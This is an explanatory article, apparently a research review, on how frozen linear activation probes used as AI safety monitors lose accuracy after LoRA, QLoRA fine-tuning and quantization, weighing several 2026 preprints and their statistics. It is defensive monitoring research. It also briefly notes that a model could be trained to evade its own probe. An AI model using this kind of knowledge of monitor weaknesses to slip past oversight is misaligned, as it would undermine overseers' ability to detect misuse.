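# How frozen activation probes hold up after fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

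## What is a frozen probe, and what changes underneath it?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text to predict some property of that text, such as whether a request is harmful or contains personal data. A developer usually trains a probe once, on one version of a model, but the model usually changes afterward. Companies compress it so that it costs less to run, fine-tune it for a customer, or replace it with a new release. A frozen probe is one that is kept unaltered through such a change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that frozen probes often lose accuracy after LoRA, a common and inexpensive kind of fine-tuning.

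Google has already deployed probes that detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed that deployment and describes probes built at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they are cheaper than having a second language model check every conversation, which can double the bill if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe works on numbers that the first model has already computed.

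### From activations to a score

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Its length, called the model's width, is 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the smallest model examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

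A prompt has many tokens but the probe needs one vector, so the developer has to choose how to combine or select the tokens' activations. Duan takes the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) averages over the whole prompt in one set of experiments and over the user's message in another. The developer also picks a layer, for example by testing every second layer on held-out prompts.

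All three of these preprints use linear probes, the simplest kind. The first step is standardisation: from each coordinate of the activation, subtract that coordinate's mean over the training prompts, then divide by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values happen to be large. Call the result z(x) for a prompt x. The score is

s(x) = w · z(x) + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add them up", and b is a fixed offset. Logistic regression finds w and b from labelled examples. It converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts the weights until the labelled prompts get high probabilities for their true labels, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. This takes surprisingly little data. Tsatsos's main training set has 450 prompts; Shire and Kim fit each probe on 3,200.

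An invented model of width two shows which changes affect the score. Suppose the training prompts have means (1, 4) and standard deviations (2, 1), and fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. A harmful prompt with activation (3, 5) standardises to (1, 1) and scores 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. After fine-tuning, the same prompt produces the activation (2, 6), which standardises to (0.5, 2) and scores −0.5, so the probe now classifies it as benign. If the activation had moved twice as far, to (5, 7), it would have standardised to (2, 3) and still scored 1.5. Only movement along w in the standardised coordinates changes the score, so you can tell little about what has happened to the probe from how far the activations have moved alone.

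### Thresholds, error rates and AUC

The developer sets a threshold T, and the probe flags every prompt that scores T or higher. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags.

For example, four harmful prompts might score 5, 3, 2 and 0, and five benign ones 4, 1, −1, −2 and −3. With T at 2, the probe flags three harmful prompts and one benign prompt, so its true-positive rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 20%. With T at 0, it flags every harmful prompt, but the false-positive rate doubles to 40%. The probe's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

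AUC leaves the threshold out. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The nine prompts above make 20 harmful–benign pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the true-positive rate plotted against the false-positive rate as the threshold slides from high to low. Some papers write AUROC.)

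In practice thresholds are strict, since most traffic is benign and every false alarm annoys a legitimate user. Shire and Kim aim for a false-positive rate of 1%. With 1,000 benign calibration prompts, T is then near the tenth-highest benign score, so its value depends on only a handful of prompts. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on a validation set, and give false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight.

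A frozen probe keeps the same weights w and b, means and standard deviations for standardising activations, layer, and threshold if it has one. Recomputing the means and standard deviations on the updated model would count as repairing the probe, even if w stayed the same. The usual comparison is with a refit probe, which is trained with labels on the updated model's activations. If the refit probe does well where the frozen one does badly, the information is still in the activations, but the frozen probe no longer detects it.

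### What an update does to the weights

Most of a model's parameters are in weight matrices, which multiply an input vector to produce an output vector. Full fine-tuning continues training from the existing parameter values and may change any of them. A model with seven billion parameters therefore has seven billion numbers to adjust, and each task produces a complete new copy of the model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Training leaves the original matrix W as it is and learns an addition to it, so that the model computes with

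W + (α/r)BA

A is a short, wide matrix that reduces the incoming vector to r numbers, and B is a tall, narrow one that expands them back to full length. Together they form the adapter. The rank r is small, 16 in both Duan's and Shire and Kim's experiments, and the constant α scales the adapter's output. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so before the first training step their product is zero and the model computes exactly what it did without the adapter. Shire and Kim confirmed that their untrained adapters reproduced the original activations bit for bit at all 17 layers they evaluated.

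An adapter trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. Take the query matrix, which is part of a transformer's attention mechanism, the component that moves information between tokens. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives dimensions for the 7B model that make this matrix 3,584 by 3,584. The later Qwen2.5 series, which includes one of Duan's two models, keeps the same architecture. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 12,845,056 entries in the matrix. A rank-16 adapter has 16 × 3,584 numbers in each of A and B, or 114,688 altogether, which is 0.9% as many.

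Although A and B together have under 1% as many parameters as W, their product BA is a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix that can alter every entry of W. The rank limits the change in the matrix's output to 16 directions, but doesn't limit the size of that change. Developers also usually adapt more than one matrix. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found in *QLoRA* that matching full fine-tuning required adapters on all the linear layers of each transformer block. Each altered block adds its changed output to the residual stream, which later blocks take as input.

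After training, the developer can keep the adapter separate or add it to the original weights once and store the sum, which is called merged LoRA. Hu and colleagues recommend merging because the merged model needs no extra multiplication and so runs as fast as the original. Apart from rounding, the two forms compute the same thing, so a probe should receive the same activations from both. Duan therefore tests both to check whether any loss in probe performance comes from the new weights or from the way the model is served.

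Quantization changes the weights without training by storing each one with fewer bits, usually to save memory. Dettmers and colleagues introduced a format called NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve around zero, and NF4 spaces its 16 levels so that each represents a roughly equal share of such weights. The procedure splits a matrix into blocks of 64 weights, divides each block by its largest absolute value so that every weight lies between −1 and 1, and replaces each weight with the nearest level. Memory then holds the level numbers and one scale per block. Each time the model uses the matrix, the software looks up the levels, undoes the scaling and multiplies in 16-bit precision. For the query matrix above, storage falls from about 26 megabytes at 16 bits per weight to 6.4 megabytes plus the scales. The recovered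 weights differ slightly from the originals, so the activations do too.

QLoRA combines the two techniques. It stores W in NF4, decodes it for each multiplication, and trains only A and B, in 16-bit precision. Dettmers and colleagues report that this cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on a single professional graphics card. If a probe was trained on the 16-bit original, as Duan's was, QLoRA changes the model underneath it by both rounding the weights and adding an adapter trained on top of the rounded weights.

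### Why the old probe still runs, and why it may be wrong

None of these updates changes the shape of the model. The layers keep their numbering and the residual stream keeps its width, so a probe with 3,584 weights still has 3,584 numbers to multiply them by. It will return a score for every prompt and raise no error. A new generation of a model can have a different width, in which case the old probe no longer fits. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3, two generations of Google's open models, for this reason.

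Whether the score still means anything is a separate matter. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the desired output text more probable, and as Duan notes, it is under no constraint to preserve the internal geometry that a probe depends on. Elhage and colleagues describe an extreme case. One could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. All its answers would be the same, yet a probe fitted to the old coordinates could fail completely. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing so drastic, and since it starts from the old weights there is reason to hope that the new activations stay close to the old ones. But checking that the updated model still answers well is no check on the probe. (Training a model against its own probe, so that it learns to produce activations the probe misses, is a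 different case and lies outside the subject here.)

### Why developers freeze probes anyway

Fitting a logistic regression takes little compute, but Tsatsos notes that refitting a probe after an update also involves collecting labelled prompts again and extracting the new model's activations. Developers who kept their old prompts can sometimes reuse the labels. A request for malware, for example, is harmful whichever model receives it. Labels that describe the model's own conduct, such as whether it refuses a request, may no longer be true after an update, in which case someone has to relabel the prompts.

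Validation is probably the larger expense. Kramár and colleagues track nine error rates for their probes, four for false alarms on different kinds of benign traffic and five for missed attacks, including multi-turn attacks, attacks in long documents and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They also found that training directly on long prompts, instead of designing probes that can handle them, made training more than ten times as expensive. A company that serves fifty customer adapters on one model would have these expenses for each adapter. It may also have no control over the timing if another company decides when the next release comes out.

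It is harder to establish how often companies leave a probe in place while the model changes. Shire and Kim say their study assumes this practice, and they make no claim about any deployed system.

### Two meanings of "base"

Studies of frozen probes compare a "base" model with an updated one, but they use "base" differently. Yang and colleagues and Tsatsos use it in the common sense, for a model that has learned to predict text from a large corpus but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or match human preferences. Duan's base models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been instruction-tuned before Duan trained a probe on them. Shire and Kim use both kinds of starting model. Their first phase starts from pretrained models, and their second starts from models that already had some instruction training, with one exception. Duan's update is therefore a small adapter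 or a compression step applied to a finished chat model, while in half of Tsatsos's comparisons the update is all the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model.

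## How much accuracy do frozen probes lose after LoRA and QLoRA?

The most detailed figures come from Duan's benchmark, an unreviewed, single-author preprint from June 2026. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of its measurements after LoRA, 54% after QLoRA, and about 2% after quantization alone. A fall of 0.05 means the probe puts five more of every hundred random pairs of one positive and one negative prompt in the wrong order than it did before the update.

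These are percentages of cells, not of deployed probes or separate models, and many of the cells are closely related.

### What the benchmark measures

A cell is one combination of model, monitored property, update, layer and probe seed. For example, one cell is the harmfulness probe at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with seed 3 and tested after a privacy adapter. Duan's grid has two models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it), four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five seeds, which makes 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them. The other 360 required Gemma in three quantized formats that had no public version.

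The datasets for the four monitored properties vary widely in how natural they are. Harmfulness uses labelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The privacy task asks whether a text contains personal data. Refusal-compliance uses XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, some unsafe and others that only sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The high-stakes task uses synthetic data that Duan built from templates, with matched low-stakes and high-stakes versions on the same topics. All four labels describe the prompt, not the model's answer, so a lower AUC after fine-tuning cannot be due to outdated labels.

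Each task has up to 1,000 prompts, half of them positive where the data allow. Duan used 70% for training and 30% for testing, and kept prompts from the same template or pair on the same side of the split. Each probe takes as input the activation at the prompt's last token, from layer 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24. For each layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training prompts, and froze them.

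Five of the twelve updates are types of quantization. NF4 and INT8 compress only the weights, which INT8 stores in 8 bits. GPTQ and AWQ also compress only the weights, but use sample inputs to limit the damage from rounding. W8A8 reduces both weights and activations to 8 bits. Another three updates are LoRA adapters, which Duan trained separately for general instruction following, refusing unsafe requests, and rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more are the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last is a QLoRA adapter trained only for safety. Duan kept the safety and privacy training data separate from the probes' datasets and searched for verbatim overlaps, because a model trained on the test prompts might represent them unusually.

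For each cell, Duan computed the frozen probe's AUC on the same test prompts before and after the update, and applied three rules chosen before the full run:

- A cell is eligible if the AUC before the update is at least 0.75. Below that there was no useful probe to damage. All 2,520 completed cells passed.
- A cell has a big drop if its AUC falls by 0.05 or more.
- A cell is an operational failure if its AUC after the update is below 0.70.

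A probe that falls from 0.99 to 0.93 has a big drop but is still fairly good, while one that falls from 0.78 to 0.68 has a big drop and is also an operational failure. Every operational failure in an eligible cell is also a big drop, because the probe has to fall from at least 0.75 to below 0.70. Adding the two rates together would therefore count those cells twice.

### Results by type of update

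| Update | Models | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | both | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.46% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Qwen only | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.33% | 0% |
| W8A8 | Qwen only | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | both | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | both | 720 | −0.0381 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | both | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

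Quantization produced 16 big drops in 840 cells, and the adapters produced 752 in 1,680. Of those 752, 231 were operational failures. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning appears within each model, so it is not caused by the formats tested only on Qwen. QLoRA has the worst median and the most big drops, but its row is not directly comparable with the LoRA row because it contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA row averages over three kinds of training data.

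The LoRA median of −0.0374 is a poor guide to what a frozen probe typically loses, because half of the LoRA cells lost less than this and many of the rest lost far more. Duan varied the cutoff for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07 and found that the adapters' rates stayed above 35% throughout, while the rate for quantization as a whole stayed below 7%. This means that at least four in five of the LoRA cells that count as big drops at the usual cutoff of 0.05 lost at least 0.07. Only about 7% of LoRA cells fall between the median and the 0.05 cutoff.

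The large drops in accuracy cluster in particular combinations of property and layer. Privacy probes account for 360 of the 768 large drops across all updates. A developer who adds an adapter can therefore expect some probes to lose almost no accuracy and others to lose a lot, and the average drop is a poor guide to either.

Duan also measured recall (the true-positive rate) at a 1% false-positive rate, which reflects how a deployed probe works better than AUC does. Across all updates, including quantization, the median drop in recall was 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the property. These figures are rough because the larger tasks have about 150 negative test prompts, so a 1% rate allows a single false alarm and one unusual benign prompt can change the result. They also assume a threshold that gives the same false-positive rate before and after the update. Shire and Kim point out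 that Duan does not report the false-positive rate that a frozen threshold would produce.

### What the merged adapters rule out

Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference to the loss, which suggests that the extra operations of a separate adapter don't cause it. Duan paired each of the 720 LoRA cells with its merged counterpart, and the median difference in AUC change was 0.0000. A Wilcoxon test, which checks whether paired differences lean to one side, found no reliable shift in either direction (p = 0.14). Only three pairs had a big drop in one form but not the other, two with the adapter separate and one with it merged.

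Duan also measured the overlap between the lists of failing cells, dividing the number of cells on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.980 for big drops and 0.982 for operational failures. It was lower between QLoRA and the LoRA families, at 0.735 to 0.750, so adapting a quantized model harms many of the same probes and some others.

The control supports Duan's conclusion that the learned weights cause the loss and that a developer cannot avoid it by merging the adapter. The merged cells nearly duplicate the LoRA cells, so they don't make the finding more general. Without them, 960 adapter cells remain, from eight trained adapters (three LoRA and one QLoRA for each of two models).

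### Would another adapter or another task change the result?

Because one odd training run could distort figures from so few adapters, Duan trained the safety LoRA adapter with three random seeds. Probes degraded in a similar pattern each time, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024 between seeds. Duan concludes that the result didn't come from a single anomalous run, which seems right. But 0.024 is nearly half of the cutoff for a big drop and about two thirds of the LoRA median. Two developers who follow the same recipe could therefore get noticeably different drops in AUC on the same probe, and only one of them might see a big drop.

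The last token of a prompt is an unusual position because the model is about to begin its answer there, and fine-tuning aims to change the answer. In a second check, Duan repeated the test with activations from generated responses. The AUC fell by 0.0817 in these 12 cells, compared with 0.0302 for the prompt-side probes. The loss also occurs beyond the prompt's last token, then, but 12 cells are too few to establish that response probes generally do worse. If each model wrote its own responses, part of the larger fall could also come from changes in the text itself.

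The synthetic high-stakes task raises a different concern, because its template prompts are cleaner than what users write. Including it makes the overall results look milder. Without it, the rate of big drops rises from 43.33% to 47.59% for LoRA, 43.19% to 47.59% for merged LoRA, and 53.75% to 58.89% for QLoRA. The rate for quantization rises from 1.90% to 2.54%, still with no operational failures. Based on these percentages, 55 of the task's 180 LoRA cells had a big drop, but none of the 16 big drops under quantization came from this task.

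### How precise are the percentages?

Duan gives each rate a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion. If p is the observed share, n the number of cells and z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For LoRA, with p = 0.4333 and n = 720, this gives 39.8% to 47.0%. The formula treats the 720 cells as independent trials, but they aren't independent. The five probes at a given layer use the same activations and test prompts, and any two of them share most of their training data. Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, because each one adds to the residual stream it receives. A single adapter also affects all four properties and all six layers, so an unusually disruptive one makes 120 cells worse together.

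Applying the formula to fewer cells gives a rough sense of how much this matters. The first row below shows Duan's intervals. The second shows the intervals if the five seeds always agreed and so counted as one observation. The third shows them if the six layers also agreed, leaving one observation for each combination of model, property and update.

| Assumption | Quantization | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
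| All cells independent | 1.2–3.1% | 39.8–47.0% | 47.4–60.0% |
| Five seeds count as one | 0.7–5.3% | 35.5–51.5% | 39.9–67.0% |
| Seeds and layers count as one | 0.2–15.2% | 25.8–62.7% | 24.1–81.0% |

The last row is too pessimistic about layers, which do differ in how much accuracy they lose. Even in that row, the range for quantization ends well below the start of the range for LoRA, so the main contrast does not depend on the independence assumption. The ranking of QLoRA above LoRA does depend on it, because Duan's intervals for the two, which narrowly miss each other, overlap as soon as the seeds count as one.

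No row in the table accounts for the small number of models, and two models give almost no basis for estimating how much a third would differ. Shire and Kim, whose study uses more than a dozen public checkpoints, compute their pooled intervals by resampling whole pairs of models instead of single cells. They still warn that the intervals may fall short of 95% coverage because some pairs share a checkpoint. Duan's intervals have the same problem more severely. They describe the cells in this grid reasonably well but are of little use for predicting results on a model outside it.

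*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), a preprint from Qualcomm's AI research group, provides some outside evidence. In one part of the study, Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's setup. They trained probes on XSTest for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned both models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, with three seeds for each kind of update. Averaged over the same six layers as Duan's, the AUC of ordinary linear probes fell by 0.080 to 0.098 on the 3B model after LoRA or QLoRA, and by 0.048 to 0.081 on the 7B model. NF4 or INT8 quantization alone lowered AUC by 0.023 to 0.036 on the 3B model and by at most 0.003 on the 7B model.

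This supports Duan's finding that adapters do more damage than quantization, and it comes from a different group with its own adapters. The range of models is still narrow, though, since one is again from the 7B Qwen2.5 line and the other is a smaller model from the same family. The losses are also surprisingly large given Duan's results on the same dataset. Duan's sturdiest probes came from XSTest, with big drops in only 8% of cells, whereas seven of the eight average losses that Bakker and Louizos report after fine-tuning exceed 0.05.

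Duan acknowledges that the benchmark mainly uses one update strength for each type of fine-tuning. A different rank, learning rate, amount of data or number of training steps might produce a larger or smaller drop in accuracy. The 43% figure comes from a particular training setup applied to two fairly small models, so there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

### A developer would not use all six layers

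Another problem is that Duan's rates weight all six layers equally. Someone who deploys a single linear probe normally compares layers before the update and keeps the best one. If a property is easy to read at layer 16 and hard to read at layer 4, they would deploy only the layer-16 probe, but the benchmark counts the layer-4 probe equally if it reached an AUC of 0.75.

That bar is low for a safety monitor. It also affects the failure rate, because a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.76 counts as an operational failure after losing a little over 0.06, while one that starts at 0.99 must lose more than 0.29. The 13.75% rate therefore depends partly on how many mediocre probes were in the grid. Privacy probes, with a median starting AUC of 0.85, account for 179 of the 231 operational failures.

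The true loss for a deployed probe may not be small, because the layer with the highest AUC before an update could be one that the update changes most. A developer who never measures the probe again would not know. Duan's pooled rates measure how often a usable probe at an arbitrary one of these depths loses accuracy. Shire and Kim studied only the layer a developer would choose, selecting it by AUC on held-out prompts before the update. At those layers, AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in 18 comparisons, but the updates were public model releases and post-training steps, not Duan's adapters.

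## Is QLoRA worse than LoRA, and is quantization to blame?

Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update in the benchmark, even though rounding the weights to NF4 without an adapter barely affects a frozen probe. Duan attributes this to quantization becoming riskier once a developer trains an adapter on top of it. The benchmark doesn't establish this, because it compares one safety adapter trained with QLoRA to an average of three LoRA adapters trained on different data. In a closer comparison by Bakker and Louizos, QLoRA did about as much damage as LoRA.

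### Two changes to the same weights

Where LoRA turns a weight matrix W into W + (α/r)BA, QLoRA also brings in the rounding error E (the decoded NF4 matrix minus W) and trains its own adapter, B′A′, on the rounded weights. The model then computes with

W + E + (α/r)B′A′

The QLoRA matrix therefore differs from the LoRA matrix by E + (α/r)(B′A′ − BA), which is the rounding error plus any difference in what the two adapters learned.

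Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, but the errors have no particular direction, so many of them should cancel when the model adds them up. Training, by contrast, makes an adapter shift activations in the same direction on many similar prompts.

The adapter may also offset some of the rounding error. During QLoRA training the model runs on the rounded weights, so if rounding makes a desired answer less probable, training will adjust B′ and A′ to compensate. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether QLoRA should be better or worse for a probe than LoRA.

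Duan's hypothesis can be put more exactly. Let L stand for the AUC that a frozen probe loses after an update. If rounding and adaptation did their damage separately, QLoRA would cost about as much as the other two together, so the quantity to look at is

L(QLoRA) − L(LoRA) − L(NF4)

A positive value means the combination is worse than the sum of its parts, as Duan suggests. A value near zero means quantization adds only its own small degradation.

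### Duan's two rows cover different training data

Within the benchmark, the results support the claim that NF4 is nearly harmless by itself. Duan reports NF4 and INT8 together, with seven big drops in 480 cells. Even if all seven came from NF4, they would affect only 2.9% of its 240 cells, compared with 129 of 240 (54%) for QLoRA. Most of the damage after QLoRA must therefore involve the adapter.

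Testing whether quantization made the QLoRA adapter more harmful requires a comparison with a LoRA adapter trained on the same safety data. Duan trained such an adapter for both models but reports its results only pooled with those of the general and privacy adapters. The pooled LoRA row has 312 big drops in 720 cells. If the safety adapter caused 129 of them, the same number as QLoRA, the other two would have caused 183 in 480 cells, or 38%. That split is plausible, and it would mean quantization made no difference to the rate.

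Duan's repair experiment is some evidence that safety training damages certain probes more than average. Harmfulness probes lost accuracy mainly after safety-style updates, and lost only 0.017 AUC after the privacy adapter. But Duan also reports that privacy training did the most damage to privacy probes, which would raise the pooled LoRA figure. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The big drops under QLoRA and those under LoRA overlap by 0.735 to 0.750, which narrows the range a little. Duan can't have compared QLoRA's 129 cells with all 312 LoRA cells, because the overlap could then be at most 129/312, or 0.41. The comparison probably used only the matching safety cells, though Duan doesn't explain the procedure. If so, the safety LoRA adapter caused between 95 and 175 big drops, a rate of 40% to 73%. QLoRA's rate of 54% is well inside that range.

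Duan takes the imperfect overlap as a sign that adapting a quantized model causes failures of its own. But the near-perfect overlap between LoRA and merged LoRA is the wrong comparison, because those two share the same trained weights, while the QLoRA adapter came from a separate training run. Two LoRA adapters trained with different seeds might also disagree on a quarter of the cells. Duan trained the safety adapter with three seeds but doesn't report how much the three lists of failures overlap.

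QLoRA's median loss is 0.020 larger than LoRA's, but seeds of the same safety LoRA recipe could differ by 0.024. LoRA and QLoRA have the same rate of operational failures, so QLoRA's extra big drops all left the probe with an AUC of at least 0.70.

### LoRA and QLoRA on the same data

Bakker and Louizos provide the more direct test, because they used both LoRA and QLoRA to teach each of their two Qwen2.5 models to refuse, with examples based on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. (They describe both models as Duan's, but Duan's smaller model was Gemma-2-2B-it.)

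The table shows the average AUC loss of their ordinary linear probes for each model and number of examples. Each figure is the average of nine runs, which combine three fine-tuning seeds with three splits of the probe's data, and the ± values are standard errors.

| Model | Examples | Loss after LoRA | Loss after QLoRA | QLoRA minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 0.097 ± 0.005 | 0.093 ± 0.009 | −0.004 |
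| Qwen2.5-3B | 512 | 0.080 ± 0.015 | 0.098 ± 0.010 | +0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0.081 ± 0.012 | 0.048 ± 0.004 | −0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 512 | 0.051 ± 0.006 | 0.058 ± 0.011 | +0.007 |

QLoRA was worse than LoRA in two of the four comparisons and better in the other two. On average, probes lost 0.077 after LoRA and 0.074 after QLoRA. The difference is large relative to its standard errors only on the 7B model with 256 examples, where LoRA did more damage. I would not conclude that QLoRA protects probes, because the nine runs behind each figure reuse the same three adapters, so the standard errors are probably too small.

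The losses also don't add up the way Duan's hypothesis requires. NF4 alone lowered accuracy by 0.036 on the 3B model and 0.002 on the 7B model. Subtracting that and the LoRA loss from the QLoRA loss leaves −0.040 and −0.018 for the 3B model, and −0.035 and +0.005 for the 7B model. So in three of the four cases, QLoRA lost less accuracy than NF4 and LoRA did in total. The adapter may have compensated for some of the rounding, or NF4 and LoRA may have damaged the same weak probes, so that their losses overlapped.

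Both columns use the same model, monitored property, training data source and number of examples, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The comparison isolates quantization only if the rank, learning rate and other training settings also match. It also covers only one property, on which Duan's probes held up unusually well. QLoRA could still be worse for privacy probes, for example. For now, a developer who needs QLoRA's memory savings has little reason to avoid it because of the probe, but should expect to recheck the probe after either LoRA or QLoRA.

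### When quantization alone does damage

NF4 is usually harmless, but the loss of 0.036 on the 3B model is an exception. Bakker and Louizos found that the loss was concentrated in one of the six layers, which they don't name. If the other five layers lost nothing, that layer's probe lost about 0.22 of AUC, over four times Duan's cutoff for a big drop. A developer using that layer would have a badly damaged probe even without fine-tuning.

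INT8 lowered the probe's score by 0.023 on the same model, nearly two thirds of the drop with NF4, even though 8-bit rounding is far finer. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) reports a weight error 17 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4 in a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. If the size of the rounding error determined the drop, INT8 should have caused a much smaller one in the 3B model. The probe at that layer may have been so fragile that any small disturbance would lower its score.

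Varshney's preprint focuses on a different check for damage, which is whether quantization changes the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Researchers can estimate this direction by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. They then compute it again in the quantized model and compare the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

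Both directions are estimated from a limited number of prompts, so even two estimates from the same unquantized model will differ somewhat if they use different prompts. The typical cosine between such estimates is the noise floor, and a cosine of 0.98 means little without knowing whether that floor is 0.90 or 0.99.

Varshney gives a formula for it. Suppose there are n prompts in each group, split into two halves, and the activations have d coordinates. Let δ be the true distance between the group averages and σ the spread of each coordinate within a group. Each half estimates the direction from n/2 prompts per group, so the noise in each coordinate has variance 4σ²/n, and over d coordinates it adds 4dσ²/n to the squared length of the estimate. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it adds nothing on average to their dot product, which stays at δ². Dividing the dot product by the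 squared length gives

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

More prompts or better-separated groups raise the floor, and wider activations lower it. Varshney measured ρ values from 33 to 61 across six layers of the 1.5B model. With 256 prompts per group, the floor was between 0.978 and 0.994, and the formula came within 0.0008 of the measured value at every layer.

This makes some reassuring results hard to interpret. Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of the original and quantized Llama-2-7B but, according to Varshney, did not report how many prompts they used. Applying ρ to that wider model also requires an assumption. With 512 prompts per group, the floor is 0.992 under one reasonable assumption and 0.997 under another, so 0.996 could be above or below what two samples from an unchanged model would give.

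Varshney then applied the test to simulated quantization of the 1.5B model, with 89 prompts per group. At 8 bits, the direction's cosine with the original was 0.9999, and the test detected no movement. At 4 bits, the cosine was 0.9647. Rounding might only have made the estimates noisier, so Varshney repeatedly split the prompts in half within the 4-bit model and compared the directions from the two halves. Their cosine averaged 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Because 0.9647 is more than two standard deviations below that average, Varshney concludes that the direction rotated. The test is conservative because the original and quantized directions come from the same prompts and so share much of their sampling noise, which should make them agree better than two separate halves do.

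A rotation of this size is compatible with Duan's tiny losses after quantization. A probe that reads along the original direction has an AUC of 0.983 if its scores are normally distributed in each group, with means three standard deviations apart. If the direction that separates the groups rotates until its cosine with the original is 0.9647, and nothing else changes, the gap between the means shrinks to 2.89 standard deviations and the AUC falls to 0.980. Evidence that a direction has moved therefore doesn't show that a frozen probe has become much worse. Varshney's result also comes from one small model and a rounding scheme other than NF4.

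AUC can also understate the effect of quantization. If quantization raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the error rates at a fixed threshold change. Small losses in AUC after NF4 don't rule out such a shift.

Tools that read individual features may be more sensitive to rounding than a linear probe. Duan's earlier *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Duan trained the autoencoder on the full-precision model, froze it, and checked how well each feature's values on quantized activations correlated with the originals. According to Varshney's summary, 7-bit quantization could damage 18.7% of the active features even while the model's text prediction improved slightly. A monitor built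 on one such feature could therefore fail even if a linear probe, which combines thousands of coordinates, still works.

Pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights, may damage probes more than quantization does. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* reports that pruning rotates and weakens internal features in models that process images and text, while the features that survive quantization keep more of their original alignment, which a frozen probe depends on. This evidence is indirect and comes from another kind of model, and it doesn't show how much AUC a text probe would lose.

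### The experiment that would settle it

The easiest step is to report Duan's existing 240 cells for the safety LoRA adapter alongside the 240 QLoRA cells, which use the same models, properties, layers and probe seeds. This would remove the difference in training data without any new training.

A full answer needs adapters that differ only in whether the weights beneath them were rounded during training. The training examples, their order, the rank, the learning rate, the number of steps and the starting values of A would all be the same. It would also help to swap the adapters afterwards, so that each one runs on both versions of the weights:

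| Adapter | Run on 16-bit weights | Run on NF4 weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | NF4 alone |
| Trained on 16-bit weights | LoRA | LoRA adapter moved to NF4 |
| Trained on NF4 weights | QLoRA adapter moved to 16-bit | QLoRA |

Each row shows the effect of rounding when the model runs, and each column, read from the LoRA adapter to the QLoRA adapter, shows the effect of training on rounded weights. If QLoRA adapters damaged probes more than LoRA adapters even on the 16-bit weights, the cause would have to be something they learned in training, as Duan's hypothesis implies. If the extra damage appeared only on NF4 weights, the cause would be rounding at run time.

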